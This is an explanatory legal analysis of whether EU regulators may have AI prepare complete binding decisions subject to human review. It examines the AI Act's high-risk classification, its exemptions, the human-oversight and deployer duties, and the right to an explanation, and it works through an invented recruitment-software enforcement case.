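# May AI prepare a regulator's whole decision if a human then reviews it? The question under the EU AI Act

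## What is an AI-prepared regulatory decision?

A regulatory decision is a binding act by which a public authority applies rules to a particular firm or person. Examples include a fine, a refused licence and an order to take a product off the market. The authorities that monitor firms and enforce rules against them are called regulators or supervisors. In working on such decisions, their officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search files, to translate and summarise, and sometimes to draft text. *AI preparation* means the use of AI for any step before the decision takes legal form. In *full preparation*, AI does all of those steps, and the responsible official receives a complete draft decision with reasons.

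The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, has no provision on whether an authority may work this way if a human reviews the draft before it becomes binding. Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, a chapter on the Union's administrative law, points out that EU law does not define an automated administrative decision either. Much therefore depends on the review. In a *meaningful human review*, an official with the authority, competence, information and time to change the result actually examines the case. *Rubber-stamping* is signing without examining the case properly.

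### The steps of a decision

In an invented case from 2028, a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act counts the company as the *provider* of an AI system because it put the software on the market under its own name. The company deals with a *market surveillance authority*, which is what the Act calls an authority that enforces its rules.

The case starts with detection, when several rejected applicants complain that the software pushes older people down the list and an official has to decide whether to open a file. The authority then gathers facts by demanding the technical documentation, the logs and the training data, and it may run its own tests. It hears the company, which can see the case against it and answer. It applies the law, here by asking whether the training data were representative enough and whether the logs are complete. If there is a breach, somebody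 has to choose a measure. Under Article 79 of the Act, the authority can require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and it must also set a deadline. The authority then writes down its reasons, which the company needs to contest the order and a court needs to judge it. The last step is *adoption*, the legal act by which the competent official or board makes the decision its own.

In practice, an authority usually needs a provisional view of the breach before the hearing, because otherwise the company has nothing to answer. In competition cases, the European Commission sets out this view in a separate document, the statement of objections. Some draft therefore often exists before the hearing and changes after it. With full preparation, the AI system that produced the draft would also process the company's objections to it.

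Suppose the authority in the example loads the whole file into an AI system, which drafts a complete order to correct the software. The draft contains 60 statements that a reader can check against a document or a legal text. Of these, 35 concern facts in the file, such as how many applicants over 55 the training data include or which weeks are missing from the logs. Another 15 concern the law, and 10 concern the procedure and the measure, such as the date on which the company received the objections. One official has to review the whole draft and sign it. If one of the 35 factual statements is wrong, the authority may order the company to repair something that works.

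The draft also depends on judgments outside the 60 statements, such as whether a three-month deadline is fair, or whether a correction is enough when the authority could have ordered a recall. No document settles these questions, so the order could be a bad one even if all 60 statements are true.

If the provider is instead a single programmer who sells the software under her own name, the steps and the 60 statements stay the same, but the addressee is now a natural person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, then becomes relevant. It restricts *solely automated decisions*, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement, when they are about natural persons, but it doesn't protect companies.

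### How much of the work AI can do

Between a search engine and a finished order lie several degrees of preparation. In the recruitment case they would look roughly like this:

| Degree of AI preparation | What the official receives | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Logs and emails that match a query | Reads them and does everything else |
| Sorting | The documents ranked by likely relevance, some with a warning flag | Decides which of them count as evidence |
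| Extraction | Translations, a summary of the company's reply, a list of missing log entries | Draws the conclusions |
| Proposed findings | A proposed answer, e.g. that the training data fall short of the Act's standard | Accepts or rejects it, chooses the measure, writes the reasons |
| Partial drafting | Paragraphs of the reasons | Chooses the measure and completes the text |
| Full preparation | The whole draft order with its 60 statements | Reviews and adopts |

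The lines between the rows are not sharp, and even AI use in the upper rows can affect the outcome. If a search misses the one email that clears the company, an official who reads the results carefully will still not know about it. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*, the result of a 2024 inquiry by the EU's watchdog for maladministration, raised a similar concern about two tools the Commission was planning, one for competition files and one for complaints. The Commission had described both as mere support for staff, but the Ombudsman thought they might "semi-automate" decisions because they can influence the choices of the staff handling a case.

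The same note observes that nobody can expect the humans in charge to repeat all the AI's reasoning, since that would erase the gain in efficiency. This problem is worse toward the bottom of the table. Opening a search result to check whether it is relevant takes a minute, but rebuilding 60 statements from the file could take nearly as long as writing the order.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act treats AI as a potentially risky product and sets stricter rules where the risk is greater. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Most of its requirements apply to the next tier, *high-risk systems*. A system can fall into this tier because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU safety law already subjects to outside testing, or because its intended use appears in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, border control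 and access to public benefits, and lists uses such as filtering job applications. A third tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes almost nothing on the remaining systems.

Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Public bodies can be either. Marchetti reads the Act as binding on EU institutions as well as private firms, and an institution that builds its own high-risk tool takes on the provider's duties of risk management, data quality, logging and documentation.

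The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the earlier date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

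The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and most of the remaining rules since August 2026. But no authority can yet order a provider to fix a recruitment system for breaking the high-risk rules, and the invented case could not happen before the end of 2027.

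National market surveillance authorities do much of the enforcement under the EU AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also does some, and the 2026 amendments expanded its role. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the market surveillance authority for AI that EU institutions build or use, as the Commission explained in its July 2024 reply to the Ombudsman.

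### User and enforcer

The authority in the recruitment case has two roles under the Act. It enforces the Act against the company, and it is a deployer of its own drafting software, just as an employer that buys the company's ranking tool is a deployer of that tool. If the authority's own engineers built the drafting software, it is also a provider. The ranking tool is high-risk because of what employers do with it. The drafting tool is classified separately, according to what the authority does with it, and the authority's power to enforce the Act against others does not exempt it.

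The EDPS both enforces the Act against EU institutions and uses AI itself. According to an EDPS data protection notice (2026), its staff use GPT@EC, a general-purpose generative AI service. The Commission, whose AI the EDPS supervises, runs that service.

### What regulators already give to AI

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has described its tools in more detail than most. Here the ECB is a user of AI, and the law it enforces is banking law. Pedro Machado, one of its representatives on the board that runs this supervision, went through the tools in a Lisbon speech, *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025). Agora is a shared store of supervisory data. In October 2025 staff still had to write a script to query it, but the ECB was about to let them ask in plain English. Athena searches millions of pages of documents, summarises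 them and shows its sources. Delphi combines market indicators with social media to pick up early signs of trouble at a bank, so it belongs to the detection step. Medusa, which searches documents on supervisory findings and measures, is used much later in a case.

Heimdall supports "fit and proper" assessments, which check whether someone is suitable to help run a bank. It translates the questionnaires that banks submit and highlights the relevant passages, and it has been in use since June 2022, according to the ECB (2023). This is extraction on the scale above, and Machado insisted that Heimdall "does not decide". But the assessments are about individual people, so its use is already close to the variant with the single programmer.

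These tools are widely available. PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors* reported a count by Elizabeth McCaul, then also on the ECB's supervisory side, of 14 applications and platforms in three years, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and the national supervisors. The user figure dates from about 2024 and covers people with access to a tool, not decisions that a tool helped to prepare.

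In 2024, the Commission planned to use software to sort documents in competition cases, where a single investigation can bring in millions of internal company papers. Case handlers label a sample, the software ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the ranking improves as they correct it. In a September 2024 meeting with the European Ombudsman, Commission officials said that other competition authorities had used such tools for over a decade and that courts had accepted them. The documents case handlers find can become evidence in the statement of objections or the final decision.

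For complaints about breaches of EU law by member states, the Commission was testing a more ambitious tool, CHAI, which finds sources and uses generative AI to pre-draft the reply. The officials stressed that these replies are not binding decisions. Where the process did end in a binding decision, the AI was used only for sorting. Both projects were at an early stage then, and this division may have changed since.

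Marchetti's wider survey similarly shows that EU bodies use AI mainly to process and analyse data, and far less often to make individual decisions or determine their content. One exception is software at the EU's trademark office, EUIPO, that suggests classification codes for the images in trademarks. An official can review an automatic result in a registration in light of the parties' arguments. Another exception is the EU's travel authorisation system, where the border agency Frontex must check for errors when the system automatically refuses somebody.

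None of these accounts describes an authority that gets a complete draft of a binding decision from AI. But they mostly cover official systems and leave out officials who use a chatbot on their own. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which summarises work by the Commission's in-house researchers, gives a glimpse of this informal use. In 31 interviews, the researchers found generative AI in daily use for drafting emails, summarising reports and even flagging compliance issues. That many interviews can establish that a practice exists, but how common it is among officials who write binding decisions remains unknown.

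### The rules regulators set for themselves

The fourth rule in the European Commission's 2023 *Guidelines for staff on the use of online available generative Artificial Intelligence* forbids staff to "directly replicate" the output of a generative model in public documents such as Commission texts, "notably legally binding ones". Read literally, this would stop an official from pasting an AI-written order into a decision. An official who reworded the order would probably comply, even if every finding in it came from the model.

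The rule also covered only third-party tools on the open internet, such as ChatGPT, and left in-house tools to a case-by-case assessment. A year later the Commission had an in-house tool for this kind of work. European Commission's *Commission launches new general-purpose AI tool GPT@EC* (2024) lists drafting texts first among the tool's uses.

The Commission has since revised the guidelines. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who dates the latest version to May 2025. Le Borgne's public document request of November 2025, *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, asked for access to a July 2025 revision, and the Commission released an "AI Guide for staff" on the same online tools. The fourth rule therefore dates from 2023, and anyone who wants to invoke it against an AI-drafted decision today would first have to check that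 the newer guide still contains it.

The complaint that RTÉ reported concerned a link generated with ChatGPT, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had found in a Commission reply to a request for documents. The spokesperson answered that "there is always human oversight". That oversight may differ between departments. In its July 2024 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission had conceded that it had no standard process for verifying its AI tools' output and that the owner of each system defined one. It was then working on common guidelines.

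The ECB's stated principles do not ban drafting with AI, and Machado mentioned in passing a tool "proposing a paragraph for a letter". The principles cover how staff treat the output. The evidence should always be one click away, and for any material output that affects a bank, human judgement should be central to the work and "not merely 'in the loop'". Every use of AI, including prototypes, must first pass an internal risk assessment. Machado also said that banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to the supervisor, whose staff use AI to review it, and that real risks can go unnoticed as a result. The recruitment case could easily run into the same problem. The ECB's remedy is to sample raw data, compare the bank's account with independent indicators and distrust anything that looks too neat.

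EUIPO updated its rules on generative AI in June 2026. According to Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), staff remain fully responsible for whatever they generate with AI and must check it for errors and bias before using it further, and human oversight applies at every stage.

The European Ombudsman has a much stricter rule for its own office. Its staff use GPT@EC for research and summarising long documents, but not to take decisions, make recommendations, assess whether a complaint is admissible, determine outcomes or set priorities among complaints. A market surveillance authority with that rule could not have AI prepare the draft with the 60 statements, because the draft proposes an outcome. The Ombudsman's advice to the Commission was more permissive. It allowed AI to research, draft and even make proposals, as long as the people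 who decide remain fully responsible and verify the proposals "meaningfully".

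## Does the AI Act cover the tools a regulator uses to prepare decisions?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) covers regulators that use AI, but a tool that drafts orders against companies will usually fall outside its high-risk category, even if it writes the whole order.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of where the category ends. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft appeared on 19 May, more than three months later than expected, and has no formal timetable for adoption. The public could comment until 23 June. Even the final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

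### The tool's intended purpose

Classification starts with the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If Annex III lists that use, the system is high-risk unless an exemption in Article 6(3) applies. AI in regulated products such as lifts can also be high-risk, but that rule has little relevance to drafting software.

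Human review doesn't matter at this first step. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it can't change what a system is for. An authority therefore can't take a listed tool off the list by promising that an official will check every draft, and an unlisted tool stays unlisted even if nobody checks its output.

Many officials will use a general chatbot rather than a tool built for drafting orders. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission says that if a provider presents such a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. On this view, an assistant such as GPT@EC could be high-risk because its provider never ruled out using it on,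 say, benefit claims.

If the provider did rule that out and an authority goes ahead anyway, Article 25 makes the authority the provider of a high-risk system, with all a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the original provider must normally give the new provider technical access and information about known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An authority that repurposes a commercial chatbot could therefore have to produce documentation that it has no means of writing.

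### Benefits, police, borders and courts

Four of the eight areas in Annex III could plausibly apply to a regulator. Each area covers only the uses listed under it.

Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether natural persons are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This includes many systems that help prepare decisions. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that recommends to a case handler whether somebody should get unemployment benefit, and another that only flags suspicious applications for a human to investigate. A benefits office that used AI to draft its decisions would clearly be using a high-risk system. But software that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement is outside point 5(a), because a company isn't a natural person.

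Point 6 covers law enforcement, which in the Act means work on criminal offences, such as investigating them or executing the penalties. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which includes fining companies. Whether work counts as law enforcement depends on the task, whatever the body is called. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 59, systems intended specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities don't count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Nor do systems intended specifically for financial intelligence units, the offices that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, when they carry out administrative tasks under anti-money-laundering law.

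The Commission would extend this reasoning to EU-level administrative bodies working in the same fields. It gives the example of customs software that estimates whether a shipment breaks rules such as those on food safety or intellectual property. If customs officers also used the software to detect crimes, it could become high-risk, provided that use was listed in point 6.

It is less clear whether AI used to prepare fines is high-risk. The Commission describes the exempt compliance checks as ones "that are not punitive in nature", and a fine is meant to punish. The Commission also excludes administrative offences from point 6, but in the same paragraph it says that "criminal offence" is a concept of EU law, so the label in national law isn't decisive. To decide whether an offence is criminal, the European courts look at that label, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.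 A company facing a very large fine could therefore argue that its case is criminal and that the AI used to prepare the decision is high-risk.

Even then, most of point 6 would not apply, because four of its five uses concern people: assessing who might become a victim, detecting lies, predicting who will offend, and profiling. The fifth, point 6(c), is evaluating the reliability of evidence, which could apply to a file about a company. The Commission reads it as covering tools that assess whether a document is forged, a witness is credible or a piece of evidence fits the rest, but not tools that search, translate or arrange the file. A system that drafts a complete decision has to weigh conflicting evidence, so point 6(c) would probably cover it in a case that counts as criminal.

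Point 7, on migration, asylum and border control, includes AI used to help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. These cases are also about individual people.

Point 8(a) most closely describes full preparation. It covers systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. The Commission's first example is a system that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, identifies the relevant law and case law, and drafts the judgment. Apart from the word "judgment", this description could fit the tool in the recruitment case. But such a system is high-risk only in a court. The Commission states that data protection and competition authorities, when they act as administrative bodies, are not judicial authorities even though they decide cases. The same reasoning should apply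 to a market surveillance authority.

The second half of point 8(a), on alternative dispute resolution, could still apply to some regulators. The Commission includes certain professional disciplinary and regulatory bodies under it, because they often settle complaints between practitioners and clients. A tool that helps determine the outcome is high-risk if that outcome binds even one side. A regulator that both fines firms and issues binding decisions in disputes could therefore need to treat the same software differently in its two roles.

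None of these lists includes licensing as such. In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can restrict rights. They give this as an example of harm from "other AI systems", meaning those that are not high-risk. So the legislature had such tools in mind in July 2026 and did not classify them as high-risk.

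The ECB's Heimdall tool is a harder case because it supports "fit and proper" assessments of individuals. Such an assessment is probably not part of "recruitment or selection", a use the Act lists under employment, because the bank selects the person and the supervisor only vets the choice. But the wording doesn't exclude the opposite reading.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets one of four conditions. These matter to the benefits office and the court. The authority in the recruitment case does not need an exemption, because its tool is not on the list. But Article 6(3) is informative about full preparation, because it shows which kinds of help the legislature considered harmless in sensitive areas.

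| Condition | Examples in recital 53 | Limits in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Structuring raw data, sorting incoming documents into categories, finding duplicates | No scoring or ranking, no labels such as "useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Improving a text that somebody has already drafted | Refinement only, with no materially different result |
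| (c) Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Works only after the human assessment and proposes no new one |
| (d) Preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching, processing and linking | No recommendation or evaluation of the specific case |

The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also does not let a provider rely on a general claim that a system is harmless; the provider has to show that the system meets one of the conditions.

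Conditions (b) and (c) both presuppose that a human has already completed some work. This is plain from the wording of (b). In (c), the "proper human review" protects an earlier human assessment, although the phrase might seem to cover review of an AI draft. For example, the system may flag that a refusal departs from similar past cases, and an official may then reconsider it. When AI prepares the whole decision, there is no earlier human assessment to reconsider.

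To meet condition (b), which requires a previously completed human activity, an official might write two lines, "breach established, order correction", and let AI supply twenty pages of reasons. That would be a very broad reading of the condition. In one of the Commission's examples, managers decide on promotions, write the justifications and assign the ratings before AI improves the language without creating new content. In another, a judge finishes a draft and the system then lists factual points in the file that the draft seems to overlook. So the exemption covers AI that checks a human's draft, but not AI that writes the draft for a human to review.

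Preparing a whole decision does not meet condition (a), because the task is neither narrow nor procedural. Some sorting tasks do not meet it either. For example, the software that ranks documents by likely relevance in competition cases would probably fail it if competition cases were on the list.

The remaining condition, (d), covers preparatory tasks, but it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "preparation" suggests. The Commission takes a preparatory task to be one that comes before the actual assessment, and Recital 53 requires the output's possible impact on that assessment to be "very low". A tool that gives a case handler the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify, because it doesn't evaluate the case. The Commission doesn't regard a task as preparatory if the system is meant to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", and a draft order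 with reasons contains both.

In the Commission's examples about benefits, a tool can be high-risk even if it only helps a case handler prepare a decision. A chatbot that tells the case handler the applicant's age is not high-risk, but one that answers legal questions about that person's application is. A tool that summarises medical reports is not high-risk if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the original reports. In the courts, a system that drafts decisions in small claims is not exempt, however routine the cases are.

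It is therefore right that a full AI draft could rely only on condition (d). On the Commission's reading it fails that one too.

One example in the draft supports the opposite view. The Commission treats a system for deciding in advance where to place firefighters or flood barriers as preparatory, and mentions that analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm its output. If confirmation were enough, any draft that an official confirms might count as preparatory. The system probably counts as preparatory because it plans for emergencies that have not happened yet, so there is no individual case to evaluate. But the Commission doesn't say this explicitly, and somebody defending an AI-drafted benefit decision could fairly cite the example.

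An authority also can't avoid the conditions by splitting the work into small tasks. The Commission assesses connected systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and it expressly includes coordinating AI agents. It gives the example of a system for repetitive court cases that groups similar claims, looks up earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one. Grouping claims could be exempt on its own as a preparatory task, but the combined system is high-risk.

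The exemptions are also unavailable to any listed system that *profiles* natural persons, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's reliability, health or economic situation. This rule affects only systems that Annex III already covers, so profiling doesn't bring other systems into the annex. Not every use of personal data is profiling. Customs software that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route, its container number and information about the traders evaluates goods, and the Commission doesn't count this as profiling.

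### Registration after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus delayed these rules but did not change their content. Its additions to Article 6 concern safety components in products, so the link to Annex III, the four conditions and the profiling rule remain the same. The rules now start to apply in December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in service by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

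The amendments did change registration. A provider who relies on Article 6(3) classifies its own system. It must document its reasoning before the system goes into use, and enter the system in a public EU database. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, records that the Commission proposed amending the registration requirements in November 2025. The legislature kept registration for exempted systems, calling it crucial for public accountability, but deleted two of the required items, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but not the explanation. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, and they can fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

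This duty covers only systems that would be high-risk without the exemption. A benefits office's AI tool for translating application forms must therefore be registered, but a competition authority that used AI to draft entire fining decisions would not need to register anything, because its tool is not on the high-risk list. This is an odd result if the register is meant to let outsiders see how public bodies use AI on sensitive matters.

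### What applies to a tool that is not high-risk

A tool outside the high-risk category does not have to meet the requirements for risk management, logging, technical documentation or, under Article 14, human oversight. Few other rules apply. The prohibitions in Article 5 cover everyone, and Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, Article 4 has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding in any individual. An authority could comply by offering decent training, without testing whether the official who signs the orders can spot an invented citation.

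Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. This could cover published decisions, but the disclosure duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An authority that reviews its AI drafts and publishes them under its own name would therefore normally not have to tell readers that AI generated them.

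The 2026 amendments also allow deployers to process sensitive personal data to look for bias, including in systems that are not high-risk, if this is strictly necessary and done under strict safeguards. An authority could use this permission to check whether its drafting tool treats some groups worse than others, but the new article does not require it to.

The classification also doesn't determine whether the use is lawful. The European Commission says the systems it lists as examples must still comply with other legislation. For a regulator, that includes data protection law and the general rules on administrative decisions.

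### The ECB's opinion

EU bodies are deployers on the same terms as national ones, and the 2026 amendments left them under the supervision of the EDPS.

A sentence in the European Central Bank's opinion of 13 March 2026 on the proposed amendments seems to conflict with this. The ECB wrote that the amendments impose no additional obligations on it as a banking supervisor, "nor does the ECB need to apply the AI Act in its supervision" (European Central Bank, 2026). Since ECB staff use AI tools for supervision, a hasty reader could conclude that the ECB considers those tools exempt.

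The rest of the opinion suggests that "apply" has a narrower meaning, which is to enforce the Act against banks. The ECB says that assessing conformity, identifying breaches and enforcing the Act are tasks for market surveillance authorities and fall outside its own mandate. In the notes to its proposed wording, it worries that market participants might get the "incorrect impression" that it applies the Act when it supervises banks. The opinion deals with the banks' AI, such as their credit scoring models, and with how supervisors should share information about it.

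The ECB asked for a new paragraph 13 in Article 2 stating that the Act is without prejudice to the powers of banking supervisors, but the paragraph 13 that the legislature adopted is about AI in regulated products. The requested clause would probably not have exempted the ECB's own software anyway, because a supervisor can keep all its powers over banks and still have duties as the user of a drafting tool.

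The ECB's duties as a deployer therefore come from the ordinary rules, not the opinion. For most of its tools, these duties are as light as other regulators', because the ECB supervises banks and Annex III is mostly about individuals.

### The company and the programmer

In the recruitment case, the tool drafts an order that requires a company to correct its software. The order doesn't grant or withdraw a public benefit, and it doesn't concern anyone's right to enter or stay in the EU. The authority is an administrative body and isn't prosecuting a crime. The file contains a lot of data about rejected applicants, but the authority isn't deciding anything about them. On the Commission's reading, the drafting tool is not high-risk, whether it found one missing log entry or wrote all 60 statements.

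In practice, if the tool is a general chatbot, its documentation has to clearly exclude the high-risk uses. An authority that builds its own tool also writes the documentation, so it would be classifying its own software. Depending on how the member state has divided the work, it might also be the body that checks the classification.

The tool stays outside the high-risk category even if the order goes to the single programmer instead of the company. She is a natural person, and the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings. But Annex III lists uses of AI, and ordering the correction of a product is not one of them, whoever receives the order.

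The result could change if national law treated her breach as a criminal offence and the authority investigated it as one. A tool that weighed the evidence against her would then fall under point 6(c). If it also estimated how likely she was to reoffend, it would be profiling her, and no exemption could apply.

She could also challenge the order in court. If the judge used the same software on the same file to draft the judgment, the software would be high-risk in that use.

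## What does the Act require of the human who decides?

The AI Act requires almost nothing of the official who signs a regulatory decision. Its rules on human involvement concern the person who oversees a high-risk AI system, and they do not require the same person to adopt the decision.

The drafting tool in the recruitment case isn't high-risk, so Articles 14, 26, 27 and 86 don't apply to it. They would apply to a benefits office whose AI system drafts orders to repay housing benefit. Suppose the system drafts an order for a tenant to repay €4,000, and an official reviews it. The rules for such a case are the best evidence of what the legislature meant by human oversight, and a regulator whose tool isn't listed as high-risk could follow them voluntarily.

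### Oversight as a design duty

Article 14 addresses providers, who under paragraph 1 must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty binds the benefits office only if it is also the system's provider. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

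Human oversight under paragraph 2 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Approving drafts without reading them arguably fits that definition, so a provider of drafting software can't assume its users will be careful.

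Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds them into the system, where this is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could build a screen that shows the tenant's payslip next to each statement about her income, or specify a daily limit on the number of drafts per official for the benefits office to apply.

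Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies the list to the repayment order.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the official |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it often misreads the payslips of people with two jobs |
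| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She notices that she has stopped opening the payslips |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "92%" next to a finding is a probability or a similarity score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects the draft and writes her own order |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She halts it when a whole batch of drafts contains wrong amounts |

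The stop button makes more sense for a robot than for a text that has no effect until somebody signs it. More importantly, all five entries are abilities, so a provider can give the official every one of them and she can still sign each draft unread.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the second ability, awareness of automation bias. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough. The wording partly supports that reading, since it only tells providers to enable awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the warning worked. This is a good argument for making providers test their interfaces with real users, but it doesn't address what follows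 when an interface passes the test and the official ignores its warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 names only over-reliance. An official can also err by rejecting a correct draft, which could harm the tenant if the draft had found that she owed nothing. They suggest that the legislature may have chosen to tolerate human errors as long as decision-making power doesn't shift to the machine.

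Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act or decide on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. According to recital 73, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record the checks.

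Elsewhere, for example in Article 26(10), the Act forbids decisions in police work that have adverse legal effects and rest solely on the output of certain biometric systems. The legislature therefore made some decisions depend on a human check, but not decisions on benefits, asylum or court cases.

### What the authority must do

Article 26(2) requires the benefits office, as a deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the tenant that it uses a high-risk system in deciding her case. Otherwise it may organise its staff as it likes. Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time per file or require the overseer to look at every file.

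The office might therefore appoint three specialists to oversee the system and let forty case officers sign the drafts. Only the specialists would then need the training and authority that Article 26 requires. The Act doesn't expressly rule this out, but a court could well see it as an evasion, because under Article 14 somebody should be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and only the case officers know the situation in each case.

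Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act's duties don't match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, which the provider controls, but also to workload, tiredness and task complexity. The office controls the workload, yet Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. They argue that "necessary competence" should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of the bias to the extent that they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, and it probably is, but it would only require deployers to raise awareness, not to reduce the workload.

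Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The body has to describe the process in which it will use the system, the people affected, the risks to them, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A regulator that planned to have AI prepare its whole decisions would have to put the plan in writing, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

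The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this assessment easier. The office can now refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office will provide a template questionnaire. The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission may explain how much support an overseer needs. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay to December 2027 covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Articles 14, 26 and 27.

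### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

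If the tenant asks for an explanation, the answer may be that the system wrote the entire order and an official approved it. Article 86 would bring this to light but does not prohibit it. Recital 171 describes the right to an explanation as applying to decisions based "mainly" on the output of a high-risk system. The legislature evidently expected authorities to make such decisions and required them to explain how they did so.

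The right doesn't apply where other EU or national law provides for exceptions. The Act also doesn't define "affected person", so it is unclear whether a company can use the right. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) mentions self-explanations by generative models as one technique for complying with Article 86. An office using this technique would rely on the drafting system to describe its own part in the decision.

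Article 86 is not in the delayed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are delayed. It therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

### Judges and other officials

Recital 61, which explains why AI tools for courts are high-risk, allows AI to support the decision-making power of judges but not to replace it, with the wording "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" in the text published by the Council of the EU. The Act has no equivalent sentence for administrative authorities.

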